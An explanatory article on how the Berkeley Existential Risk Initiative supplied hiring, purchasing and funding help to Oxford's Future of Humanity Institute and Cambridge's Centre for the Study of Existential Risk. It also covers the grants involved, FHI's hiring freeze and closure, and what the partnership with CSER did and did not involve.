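# The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's support for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

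## What BERI does for university researchers

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is an independent US public charity that gives free practical help to university researchers who study existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its long-term potential. It hires people for them, pays their bills and buys what they need. Andrew Critch founded BERI in 2017, and Sawyer Bernath ran it from 2020, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which Bernath last edited in July 2022. (The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) Elizabeth Cooper joined as Bernath's deputy in 2023. Their forum profiles now list Cooper as Executive Director and Bernath as a board member.

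Two British centres were among BERI's first partners. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy from 2005 to 2024. According to a 2017 FHI activity update, its researchers worked on AI, biosafety and the long-run consequences of present choices. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a Cambridge research centre that opened in 2012 and whose co-founders include the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn. Its staff also advise governments. The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report* lists advice to an EU expert group on AI ethics and a talk in Parliament on pandemics.

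### Why money can be hard to spend

A research group can win a large grant and still wait weeks to buy a laptop, because the grant usually goes to the university and the group has to follow the university's rules to spend it.

Bernath gave examples of this problem in a 2022 forum post, *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty*. BERI's collaborators had wanted to hire a software engineer, a graphic designer or a copy editor, or a research assistant for a month at two days' notice. They also needed to pay for monthly software subscriptions, pay contractors in other countries, and buy from suppliers that their university did not support.

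Bernath named the tasks but not the rules behind them, so this explanation is general reasoning about large universities, not a finding about Oxford or Cambridge. Putting someone on a university's payroll normally involves a graded post, an advertisement, eligibility checks and a monthly cut-off date, which is reasonable for a three-year fellow but excessive for four weeks of work. Purchasing offices prefer suppliers they have already vetted. A new supplier has to fill in forms before it can send an invoice, and procurement rules may require several quotes. Purchase orders don't suit a $20 monthly subscription that renews automatically on a credit card. Before the first payment to a contractor abroad, the finance office has to resolve questions about tax and employment status. Most of these rules have a decent purpose, such as protecting public money or the worker, but they require almost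 as much effort for a tiny job as for a large one.

BERI's earliest backers also saw advantages in its working outside a university. The Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017), the payout report for a $14,838 grant, explained that BERI was independent of any university so that it could help several organisations and move faster than a university could. Four months later Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, recommended $403,890 for BERI's core staff and its work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley. In its grant page, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017), Open Philanthropy wrote that the money would go towards contractors and part-time employees, and that its impression was that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend flexibly. Both funders were explaining why they had just given BERI money, so their accounts are weak evidence of how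 bad university delays are, though they do establish BERI's purpose.

The hurdles probably have little to do with existential risk as a subject. In the 2022 post, Bernath thought it unlikely that researchers in this field run into unusual trouble because they attempt odd, unpublishable things.

In its April 2021 call for applications, BERI said its standard offer covered equipment, food, software, an Uber account for travel, and the hiring of experts to support research. BERI had also built web pages and coordinated events for CHAI. It provides all of this to researchers for free.

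### A research assistant at two days' notice

Bernath's post covers the research assistant in only half a line, but this is still the best example to work through, and other BERI posts describe most of the missing steps.

Suppose a researcher at a university centre has a deadline in a month and knows a graduate who could check the data. The researcher writes to BERI with the task, its length and the rate of pay. BERI checks that it has money for this centre and signs an agreement with the graduate, who becomes a contractor for BERI rather than an employee of the university. The graduate takes instructions from the researcher and gives the researcher the results, and BERI pays the invoice. The university does not have to create or advertise a post, add anyone to its payroll or approve a supplier.

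Two days is presumably possible only when the researcher already has a candidate. Otherwise BERI has to find one as part of its service. In *BERI is Hiring*, Cooper (2024) reported that over a year as Deputy Director she spent 35% of her time on direct support for collaborations, including check-in calls, hiring rounds, payments, reimbursements and purchasing. She also wrote that, apart from the core staff, BERI's employees and contractors are all "embedded" in the groups they support and have no part in running BERI. This is the best evidence that the researcher, not BERI, directs the daily work.

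In 2026, for example, BERI advertised for a part-time executive research assistant for Jaime Fernández Fisac's Safe Robotics Laboratory at Princeton, whom BERI would hire. The job paid $35 to $50 an hour for ten hours a week, or roughly $9,000 to $13,000 over the initial six months. BERI strongly expected to extend the job if fundraising went well.

### What an outside charity cannot do

BERI is a separate legal body, and some limits follow from that alone. (This is reasoning from its legal position, not a list that BERI has drawn up.)

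BERI cannot appoint anyone to a university post. Someone BERI hires therefore has no university job title, no right to the university's employment terms and no authority to supervise its doctoral students, unless the university separately grants these. BERI also cannot require a department to give an outsider a desk or a login.

BERI also cannot release a grant that a faculty holds, because the funder's agreement is with the university and only the university can pay the money out. If a faculty stops a group from spending, BERI can help only with money it has received itself. This became an issue at Oxford, where the Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring in 2020 and closed the institute four years later.

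BERI's help also depends on belonging to a supported group. In its January 2022 collaborator survey, one anonymous respondent complained of losing eligibility after leaving an organisation and having to move the work's operations to another provider.

### Grants given and services paid for

In its first years BERI also made grants, which are easy to confuse with its work for university researchers in old lists of recipients. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* dates the first grants programme to September 2017, with $100,000 each for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does AI safety research, and the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of new technology. In December 2017 Tallinn gave the programme about $5 million. A month later BERI awarded $800,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning,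 to help it buy a permanent venue. That award was about twice as large as the Open Philanthropy grant for BERI's own staff and its work with CHAI.

None of this was a service to university researchers. Recipients got a cheque and spent it themselves.

In August 2019 BERI announced that it would hand over the work of granting Tallinn's donations to charities, with Critch overseeing the transfer. It kept making small grants to individuals as part of particular collaborations. A reader later noted under the announcement that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) seemed to be running some of Tallinn's grant-making by then. SFF recommends grants, and donors, chiefly Tallinn, pay them.

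BERI also gets some of the money for its services through SFF recommendations. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of BERI-SERI Collaboration* reproduces a 2021 entry for a $333,000 recommendation to support BERI's work with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university programme. The money came from Tallinn, and the recipient was BERI, rather than Stanford. BERI sets the money aside for SERI and spends it on requests from SERI's researchers that it approves. Anyone who searches a grants database for a donor's gifts to a centre can easily miss such funding, because BERI may be the recipient on record.

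Other funders have also supported university research through BERI, sometimes for large purchases. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,126,160 for BERI to set up a computing cluster for CHAI and hire a part-time administrator to manage it. An earlier Open Philanthropy grant of $705,000 was partly for BERI to employ machine learning researchers to work with CHAI for a year.

A donor can also split funding between a university and BERI. In 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling $380,800 to the University of Chicago and BERI for one summer research fellowship. Longterm Wiki's *University of Chicago* lists the university's part as $245,000, which leaves about $136,000 for BERI. Presumably the university pays for what fits its systems and BERI handles the rest, though the grant description does not include this detail.

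According to the EA Forum entry, by July 2022 BERI had received more than $7 million from Tallinn, more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $1.6 million from SFF, $100,000 from the Future Fund and about $5 million from other donors. The Future Fund belonged to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November, and BERI later returned its FTX money. Without that money, the total is about $17 million. A year later, BERI put its total university support since 2017 at over $6 million. Its early grant-making probably explains much of the difference.

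### From three universities to fifteen countries

Several of BERI's calls for new applicants include a running total of its support for university groups. The May 2020 call put the total at over $1 million since 2017, for groups at UC Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge. It was over $2 million in April 2021 and over $6 million in July 2023. These are round minimums, and BERI is the only source for them. Taken at face value, they imply that BERI gave about as much support in the year after May 2020 as in the three years before it, and roughly $4 million more between April 2021 and July 2023. The totals aren't broken down by university, so they don't show how much FHI or CSER received.

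Part of the growth came from letting more people apply. Until 2020 BERI worked with a handful of groups. In January of that year Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 in general support to help BERI establish new collaborations, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2020). In May BERI opened applications to any university group or individual researcher working on long-term risks. Successful applicants started with a limited arrangement that BERI calls a trial collaboration. SERI began one in August 2020 and in 2021 became the first to move up to a main collaboration, with the help of a $60,000 grant reported in *EA Organization Updates* (2021).

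BERI had 14 university collaborations in January 2022 and 22 by July, when Bernath's *BERI is hiring a Deputy Director* (2022) was posted. In January 2024 BERI (2024) counted 37 university groups, having taken on twice as many new ones in 2023 as in any earlier year. Its full-time core staff had just grown from one person to two. The speed that researchers praise in BERI's work from these years depended mostly on one or two people answering email quickly, and it was not obvious that BERI would stay as fast as it grew.

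The latest figures, from the forum post about the Princeton job, are more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries and over $8.26 million "in grants in 2025". These are hard to compare with the older figures because the $8.26 million covers a single year, while the earlier totals ran from 2017, and an "active collaboration" may not be the same unit as a "university group". It is also unclear from the wording whether BERI received or made the grants. When BERI last updated its donor list, in July 2025, the newest annual report on its *Transparency* page was for 2023, so there was no recent report to check the figures against.

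Some of the 115 may not be university groups. The post also advertised for a new Deputy Director, whose duties would include fiscal sponsorship. The International Documentary Association's *General Information FAQ* describes this as a contract under which a charity takes in tax-deductible donations for a project that has no charitable status of its own. According to the Bush Foundation's *Fiscal sponsorship information*, the sponsor is the grantee, and the agreement must give it complete discretion over how to use the money. A university centre that gets BERI's help still has the support of a university with its own payroll and grants, while a sponsored project may depend on its sponsor for nearly everything. BERI has not said how its current work is divided between university groups and sponsored projects.

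### The collaborator survey

The best available numbers on how much difference BERI's help makes are from the January 2022 survey. BERI sent it to 58 people, with at least one from each of its 14 collaborations, and got 28 anonymous replies. On average, respondents said that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would probably not have happened without it, and another 54% would have happened more slowly or taken more of the researcher's own time and effort. The remaining tenth or so would apparently have gone ahead much the same. Respondents said that BERI had made 1% of projects slower or more difficult.

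That last figure comes from a single reply. Five respondents skipped the question about harm. Of the 23 who answered, 22 said none and one said 20%, which averages to about 0.9%. So one collaborator had a noticeably mixed experience.

The comments were also warm. One person described "help with processes that are otherwise incredibly painful or impossible". The complaints were mild. Apart from the person who lost eligibility, somebody thought that BERI's advice was good about 90% of the time, and that they would sometimes have done better to follow their own intuition.

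I would not lean on the 35% very hard.

BERI chose which 58 people to ask and favoured those it had helped recently; 47 of them had received help in 2021. Just over half of the 58 did not reply. If all of those would have answered zero, which is an extreme assumption, the average would fall from 35% to its lowest possible value, 17%. The researchers who replied were also judging a free service that they presumably wanted to keep, and guessing what they would have done without it, which is hard even with the best intentions.

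A subtler problem, which BERI acknowledged in a footnote, is that the percentages are averages over people, not projects. If one respondent with twenty projects answered 10% and another with a single project answered 100%, the average would be 55%, even though only three of their 21 projects depended on BERI. The true share of projects could be higher or lower than the reported average.

BERI did not break the answers down by centre, so they don't show how many researchers at FHI or CSER replied, or what they said. The 2022 survey is also getting old. Most of BERI's present collaborations began after it, and in a 2024 post Cooper recommended a newer collaborator survey from that year to job applicants.

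## Support for the Future of Humanity Institute, 2017 to 2024

BERI named FHI as a likely partner within months of its own founding. In its *BERI Grant Proposal 2017* (2017), the application that led to its first grant from Open Philanthropy, BERI said it expected to support several AI safety groups over the next year, particularly CHAI and FHI. FHI had expressed interest, and a few small projects were in development. In a footnote, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, then FHI's Director of Research, said he hoped Oxford might also benefit as BERI grew, which reads more like goodwill than a working partnership.

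BERI had little to offer yet. Its staff were a volunteer executive director, a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant and a few contractors. Open Philanthropy granted all the money BERI had requested for its core team and CHAI. It did not fund an optional $245,810 for scaling up, some of which could have paid for help to other researchers, possibly including those at FHI.

Kyle Scott, who had been core to the Future of Humanity Institute's operations for several years, left for BERI in the third quarter of 2017. He would have known which jobs Oxford made difficult, and that knowledge may have helped the partnership more than a formal agreement.

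The earliest help from BERI with a known date was for a lunch in December 2017, an AI safety mixer that FHI hosted in Long Beach, California, at NIPS, a major machine learning conference. FHI reported that the lunch was well attended and that BERI had supported its organisation, but did not say whether BERI paid for it, arranged it or both. The job suited an American charity because it was a single event with a fixed date and local suppliers, more than 5,000 miles from Oxford's finance offices.

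### A record grant that FHI could not spend

Within a year, FHI had far more money than it could use. In 2018 Open Philanthropy awarded it up to £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024), a long-serving FHI researcher, wrote that much of this grant remained unspent, and blamed the faculty's limited administrative capacity for hiring and the hiring freezes that followed. His history of the institute's last years is detailed but gives one side of a dispute, and he warned readers that it "will not be unbiased, nor complete".

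The terms of the award help explain how so much money could go unused. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), the donors committed £6 million up front and earmarked further funds for recruiting staff. Open Philanthropy gave the ceiling as £13,428,434 over three years, with $12,250,810 committed so far and the rest conditional on successful hiring. That commitment is roughly £9 million, well above the £6 million in Oxford's announcement, perhaps because Open Philanthropy released the money in stages. Slow hiring would therefore have left FHI unable to spend the salary money it already had, and might have kept it from qualifying for the remainder, so some of the "unspent" grant may never have reached Oxford.

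The faculty was probably not the only constraint on hiring. Sandberg also recalled that FHI's vacancies attracted great interest but the institute often found the candidates too narrow. In 2018 it started the Research Scholars Programme, which gave promising young researchers two years at the institute, partly to produce the kind of people it wanted to hire. FHI still reached about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic, so the faculty was clearly processing some appointments. Sandberg did not estimate how much of the shortfall was due to FHI's selectiveness.

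The best-known detail in Sandberg's account is a unit of work that an FHI administrator jokingly invented, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. FHI had needed that many to get one small grant into its account within the faculty, after both the funder and the university had approved it. At two minutes an email, that is about ten hours of work, presumably spread over weeks. FHI staff remembered this grant because it was absurd, so it is weak evidence of how many emails a grant usually took. But it does show that the trouble was in the last step, inside the faculty.

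BERI could have spared FHI this trouble with a small grant, but only if the donor had given the money to BERI instead of Oxford.

### The freeze and the $478,000

According to Sandberg, the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising funds in 2020. About a year later, donors had arranged a large sum to support FHI that would not pass through Oxford.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $478,000 from Jaan Tallinn for the "BERI-FHI Collaboration" and $17,000 from Jed McCaleb, the other donor in the round. Two more entries concern FHI's Governance of AI programme (GovAI), which studied how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. BERI was the receiving charity for all four entries.

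| Donor | Purpose | Recommended amount |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | BERI-FHI Collaboration | $478,000 |
| Jed McCaleb | BERI-FHI Collaboration | $17,000 |
| Jed McCaleb | GovAI at FHI | $17,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart's AI governance work with GovAI | $253,000 |

The entries add up to $765,000, but only the first two, which total $495,000, are for the general partnership between BERI and FHI. Trager and Barnhart were collaborating with GovAI, so counting their $253,000 as support for FHI would be hard to justify.

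SFF set these sums through a procedure it calls the S-Process. Six people, the Recommenders, each estimated how much good an additional dollar would do for each applicant at different levels of funding, then discussed and adjusted their estimates. Tallinn and McCaleb chose how far to defer to each Recommender and could change the final amounts. SFF designed the procedure to favour applicants who excite at least one Recommender over those whom everybody mildly likes. The $478,000 might therefore reflect one or two people's enthusiasm for BERI's work with FHI rather than a consensus.

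It is also only a recommendation, and SFF warned that some grants might not happen if the donors found them too difficult or time-consuming to finalise. Even proof of payment would show only that BERI held money for FHI, since "general support" does not specify what BERI bought with it.

The $495,000 was about £360,000 at 2021 exchange rates, less than 3% of FHI's frozen £13.3 million. It would pay for five to seven full-time research assistants for a year at the $35 to $50 an hour that BERI offered for its recent Princeton job. BERI's total income in 2021 was $2.8 million, according to the revenue history published with its 2023 tax return, so if the donors paid the whole $495,000 that year, it made up nearly a fifth of BERI's income.

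The EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* puts FHI's total from SFF at nearly $250,000 by July 2022. SFF had recommended about twice that for the BERI-FHI Collaboration in a single round. The total is presumably lower because BERI was the recipient on record.

Donors may have turned to BERI because the faculty had stopped FHI from fundraising. The dates fit, but SFF's announcement does not give this reason. In 2021 Open Philanthropy still recommended $3,121,861 over two years, through the University of Oxford, for FHI's early-career research programmes. Either the faculty made exceptions, or the stop was narrower than Sandberg's one-sentence description suggests.

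### What a contractor could not replace

During the freeze, BERI could still do its ordinary work for FHI, such as providing a copy editor or someone to clean a dataset for a month, because this help did not require a faculty appointment. BERI could also hire without an Oxford appointment panel. This was an advantage because Sandberg recalled that in FHI's early years, outside faculty members sat on these panels and the institute had to choose some researchers partly for how well their work would make sense to other academics.

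But FHI's worst loss was of people who held or wanted university posts. Sandberg wrote that because of the freeze, the institute eventually lost its lead researchers and "especially" its promising junior cohort. If a research fellow's Oxford contract was about to run out in 2021, BERI could offer paid work but not another Oxford fellowship, so a philosopher hoping for an academic career would have good reason to take an academic post elsewhere. Each departure also left fewer people for BERI to help.

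BERI also could not take over much of the paperwork between FHI and its faculty. An outside charity could handle some of the FHI administrators' purchasing and event planning, but it could not sign the faculty's forms or negotiate with the faculty on FHI's behalf, which were the jobs that produced 308 emails. In a statement that Sandberg quotes, FHI's founder and director, Nick Bostrom, praised the administrators who had kept the institute going. One had worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks on end, and another had arrived with a Yale law degree and volunteered for the most basic office tasks.

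### Why the Governance of AI programme left

Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set up GovAI, which grew into the institute's largest team. In 2021 GovAI left Oxford to become an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it wanted to escape bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the faculty's administration.

Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) gave a different reason in *July 2021*, a payout report of the Long-Term Future Fund. Dafoe had taken a senior job at the AI company DeepMind, which prevented him from heading the centre as part of the university. The new nonprofit had asked for $257,000 to cover three months of Markus Anderljung's salary while he set it up, its legal and other expenses, and its first two hires. The fund paid $177,000 and another funder paid the rest.

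These explanations are compatible, and both have weaknesses. The fund let grantees see its reports before publication, and GovAI still had colleagues at Oxford in 2021, so nobody involved had much reason to criticise the faculty in print. Sandberg had good reason to criticise it, because he was writing after it had closed the institute.

The DeepMind job is also only a partial explanation. It explains why Dafoe did not run the programme inside Oxford, but someone else could have run it there. A possible successor was already at FHI. Ben Garfinkel, who was to lead the nonprofit jointly with Dafoe, was at the same time forming a research group from the AI governance researchers who remained at FHI. The nonprofit's application emphasised what it could do as a separate body, such as convening conferences, awarding scholarships and perhaps making grants. Most of that would have been hard under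 a hiring and fundraising freeze. Sandberg's explanation is therefore probably a large part of the truth, even if Dafoe's new job decided the timing.

Asya Bergal, who wrote up the grant, thought that by becoming independent GovAI risked losing some of the academic prestige that had helped it recruit. BERI's service let a group keep its university name while getting some practical help from outside. GovAI gave up the university name, or most of it, but gained control of its own hiring, which BERI could never have provided.

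### Other ways around the faculty

BERI was one of several outside organizations that channeled money to FHI's work. Open Philanthropy recommended $400,000 for the institute's administrative and operational expenses through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a British charity. This money was for support similar to what BERI provided, and the amount was nearly as large as Tallinn's $478,000.

Sometimes a funder paid a researcher directly. In the same 2021 payout report, Bergal and colleagues described a grant of $28,320 for James Bernardi to spend eight months on AI safety research with Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford and FHI. The fund had earlier paid David Reber to work with Cohen on the same project. Cohen got a collaborator without Oxford having to create a post, and apparently without BERI's involvement.

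FHI's allies also set up their own charity. According to its Charity Commission register entry, *Future of Humanity Foundation*, it dates from 25 March 2020 and was registered that November. Its stated objects include supporting FHI's charitable work. Bostrom chaired the trustees, who included Tallinn, FHI administrator Tanya Singh, and Nick Beckstead, who had investigated the 2018 award for Open Philanthropy. The foundation could make grants to people and organisations, provide services and sponsor research, so on paper it could have done nearly everything that BERI did for FHI.

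In practice it seems to have been small. In the year to March 2022 it took in about £270,000 and spent about £73,000, and the register entry does not show how much of that spending went to FHI and how much to other projects. Its accounts for the next two years were long overdue by the summer of 2025.

The foundation may have taken on part of BERI's role, but it probably did not simply replace BERI. Tallinn was already a trustee of the foundation when SFF recommended $478,000 of his money for BERI's work with FHI. If the foundation had been meant to replace BERI, he could presumably have sent the money there instead. The two organizations probably worked alongside each other for a while, with BERI the more experienced.

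### The closure and its causes

In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy announced that it would not renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Sandberg described the final years as "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", with a fast-moving institute stuck inside an organisation that had rigid rules and made decisions slowly. But Sandberg also put some of the blame on FHI for neglecting its relations with the faculty. This admission deserves more weight than the complaints because it went against Sandberg's own side. It also suggests that outside help may have had a drawback, since each job that BERI or another charity took over gave FHI less reason to repair its relations with the people who controlled its posts. That is speculation, and FHI might have fared worse without the help.

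The philosophy faculty has not published a detailed account of its reasons, so they have to be inferred. It had accepted a record donation, part of it earmarked for recruiting, and then had an institute of about 40 people, many of whom were not philosophers. The faculty was responsible for those appointments, but its administrative office was not set up to handle them. Sandberg's phrase, "limited faculty administrative capacity", describes a shortage of staff as much as hostility. The pandemic may also have mattered, since many universities restricted hiring in 2020, but it would not by itself explain a freeze that, according to Sandberg, lasted so long that FHI lost its lead researchers.

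Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* links the closure to a controversy over Bostrom in 2023, but a timeline written by volunteers is weak evidence of a faculty's motives. The freeze began three years before the controversy, and GovAI had left by the end of 2021. At most, the controversy could have influenced the decision not to renew the last contracts, when FHI was already much reduced.

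### When BERI's help ended

It is unclear when BERI stopped working for FHI. The partnership was still receiving funding in 2021 and almost certainly ended by the time the institute closed. BERI's 2023 tax return lists Oxford among the universities where it had main collaborations that year, but it does not name FHI, and BERI could have been helping other Oxford groups. The return also lists 25 people working on BERI's collaborations in Europe, at a cost of $249,413, without a breakdown by country or university.

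People BERI had hired for FHI did not have Oxford contracts, so the faculty's decision in 2023 did not directly end their jobs. It is unknown whether BERI moved them to other groups or let their contracts lapse.

It is also unclear what happened to any leftover money. At the end of 2023 BERI held $5.4 million that donors had restricted to particular purposes. Unspent FHI money would normally be included in that sum, and BERI would need the donor's agreement to use it for anything the donor's terms did not allow. The return also records $389,745 under "return of grant funds", but nothing connects that payment with FHI. BERI's annual reports for 2020 to 2023 summarise all of its activities and are the natural place to look for individual FHI hires and purchases.

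## Support for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

BERI also supported CSER, probably on a much smaller scale. In its first 2021 round, SFF recommended $37,000 for BERI's work with CSER, about a thirteenth of what it recommended that Tallinn give for BERI's work with FHI. It is unclear what BERI bought with the money for CSER, or whom it hired.

### When the partnership began

The partnership began sometime between BERI's founding in 2017 and May 2020. BERI's 2017 grant proposal named CHAI and FHI as likely partners, but not CSER. Bernath's *BERI seeking new collaborators* (2020) lists Cambridge among the universities where BERI had supported research groups, but does not name the groups.

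In the July 2020 edition of *EA Organization Updates*, BERI named CHAI, FHI and CSER as active collaborators and reported that six new trial collaborators were joining them. CSER was therefore almost certainly the Cambridge group that Bernath had in mind in May. It also seems to have become a partner before BERI invited open applications, so it probably never went through a trial.

The Timelines Wiki chronology of BERI, which runs to April 2018, has no entry for CSER. This is weak evidence that BERI began supporting CSER later, because the chronology mostly covers grants and changes to BERI itself and could easily omit a small job for CSER. It also omits the AI safety lunch that BERI supported for FHI in December 2017. A reasonable guess is that BERI began supporting CSER in 2018 or 2019.

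### What CSER might have needed

CSER does not appear to have had FHI's trouble with hiring. In early 2020, the year Oxford's freeze began, CSER was recruiting up to three research associates and a senior research associate on a grant that ran to August 2024. According to CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* (2020), it had also filled three posts on a new project funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, and a postdoctoral researcher was due to start in July on a separate AI grant. The pandemic then delayed some of CSER's plans. The posts were ordinary research posts with their own funding, and CSER did not need an outside charity to create them.

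In the same report CSER said it planned to recruit more administrative support "as soon as we are able". This suggests its administrators were stretched, which would have made BERI's help welcome. But CSER did not say whether the obstacle to recruiting was money, Cambridge's procedures or something else.

Neither CSER nor Cambridge seems to have explained publicly which university rules or delays BERI was meant to help CSER avoid. Bernath's 2022 examples of slow hiring and awkward purchases were not about any particular university. Cambridge presumably has payroll and purchasing rules like those of other large universities, which would slow some of the same small jobs. FHI's long dispute with the Faculty of Philosophy is not evidence about Cambridge, though.

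CSER had plenty of short-term work of the kind that BERI often handles. It hosted four visiting researchers in summer 2019, one of whom contributed substantially to a database run by CSER researcher Luke Kemp. Earlier that year, it held an exhibition in which five artists explored existential risk. BERI could have paid a visitor's expenses or hired a designer for the exhibition, but no known evidence connects it with the visitors or the exhibition.

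Either BERI or the university could have paid the two research assistants that CSER hired in 2019 to support Ellen Quigley, who studied how investors could address climate and biodiversity risks. The university may have paid them because Quigley was setting up a research programme with Cambridge's Chief Financial Officer at the time, and a centre at the university's business school jointly funded her work.

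BERI's help may still have been worth more to CSER than it cost. Many of CSER's posts depended on grants for particular projects, which usually have budgets that the centre can't easily change. A grant for research on communicating global risks, for instance, might not pay for a copy editor on an unrelated book. BERI could cover such expenses from a small budget for general support.

The jobs were not necessarily related to AI. Bernath wrote in 2022 that AI research made up most of BERI's collaborations, but CSER also works on biological and environmental risks.

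### The $37,000, and the money that went through Cambridge

The $37,000 was about £27,000 at 2021 exchange rates, and just over 1% of BERI's income that year. At the hourly rates BERI offered for its recent Princeton job, it would pay a full-time research assistant for four to six months, or one working ten hours a week for up to two years. As with the FHI money, the stated purpose was only "general support", and the sum was recommended, which does not prove that it was paid.

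In the same round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that Tallinn give CSER $145,000 through Cambridge in America, a US charity that raises money for the university. That was about 80% of the $182,000 recommended for CSER's work, and the rest was to go through BERI. All the money recommended for FHI's work in that round was to go through BERI.

This contrast suggests that BERI was a useful extra for CSER, while donors to FHI relied on it more. The Recommenders judged each application separately, so the split may only reflect how much CSER and BERI each asked for, and it does not prove that Cambridge could spend money easily. But a donor who thought Cambridge could not use new money would have had little reason to send most of it there.

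Tallinn, who gave the $37,000 to BERI for CSER's benefit, already had ties to both organisations. He was BERI's largest named donor, and CSER (2017) named him as one of its three co-founders, with the astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price. It is not improper for a founder to keep funding his own centre, but his role makes the grant weaker evidence that an outsider would have thought BERI's help to CSER worth paying for.

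The Recommenders' judgement was involved as well as Tallinn's, since they had assessed the applications and any one of them could have vetoed the round's official endorsement of a grant. Jed McCaleb, the round's other donor, was listed as giving small sums to support BERI's work with FHI and with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, but nothing to CSER by either route. McCaleb had only seven grants on the list, so I would not read much into this.

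### David Krueger's separate collaboration

In the 2021 round, SFF also recommended $1,000,000 from Tallinn for the Cambridge research group of David Krueger, a professor who works on AI safety. This money was also to go through Cambridge in America, so it was neither a grant to CSER nor money for BERI to spend.

Krueger's collaboration with BERI, which Open Philanthropy funded from 2022, was separate from BERI's partnership with CSER. Bernath noted in February 2022 that BERI helped some individual professors as well as big research groups, and it presumably worked with Krueger as an individual professor.

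Neither the $1,000,000 nor Open Philanthropy's money for the Krueger collaboration counts as part of BERI's support for CSER. From 2022, a reference to BERI's work "at Cambridge" could mean Krueger's group, so it is not reliable evidence for dating the CSER partnership.

### Whether the partnership continued after 2021

Cambridge dropped out of BERI's calls for applicants between 2021 and 2022:

| Date of call | Total support since 2017 | Universities named |
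|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Over $1 million | UC Berkeley, Oxford, Cambridge |
| April 2021 | Over $2 million | UC Berkeley, Oxford, Cambridge, "and elsewhere" |
| May 2022 | Over $4 million | UC Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT, "and elsewhere" |
| July 2023 | Over $6 million | UC Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT, "and more" |

BERI's calls in 2022 and 2023 named the same four universities as examples of where it had given support since 2017. Cambridge would have qualified even if BERI's work there had ended, so its omission does not show that BERI had stopped working with CSER. More likely, Stanford and MIT had overtaken Cambridge in size, or seemed more likely to attract applicants.

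The sums involved make the first explanation plausible. BERI's total grew by roughly $2 million between the April 2021 and May 2022 calls. Even if BERI received the full $37,000 and spent it in that time, CSER would have accounted for less than 2% of the growth.

The last firm evidence that the partnership was active is SFF's 2021 recommendation. A catalogue summary of BERI's *Mission* (2021) also lists CSER among BERI's academic partners, but the summary is machine-written, so it adds little.

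BERI's homepage still linked to CSER's website in December 2025, according to the web index NetAtlas. But it also linked to the website of FHI, which had closed 20 months earlier, so BERI evidently keeps links to former partners. The homepage also linked to Krueger's lab.

BERI's annual reports may show whether its work with CSER continued, but they start with 2020, which is probably too late to cover the beginning of the partnership.

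### CSER's position at Cambridge

CSER has outlasted FHI and is still part of the University of Cambridge. An undated member list on *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a page run by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, includes two of the researchers whose appointments CSER announced in early 2020. One of them, John Burden, was due to arrive as a postdoctoral research associate and is listed as a senior research associate. CSER thus kept at least some of its new recruits, and promoted one, in the years after 2020, when FHI was losing much of its junior cohort.

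CSER's position within Cambridge is less certain. *About CSER*, an undated page from the university's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), describes it only as an interdisciplinary research centre within the university.
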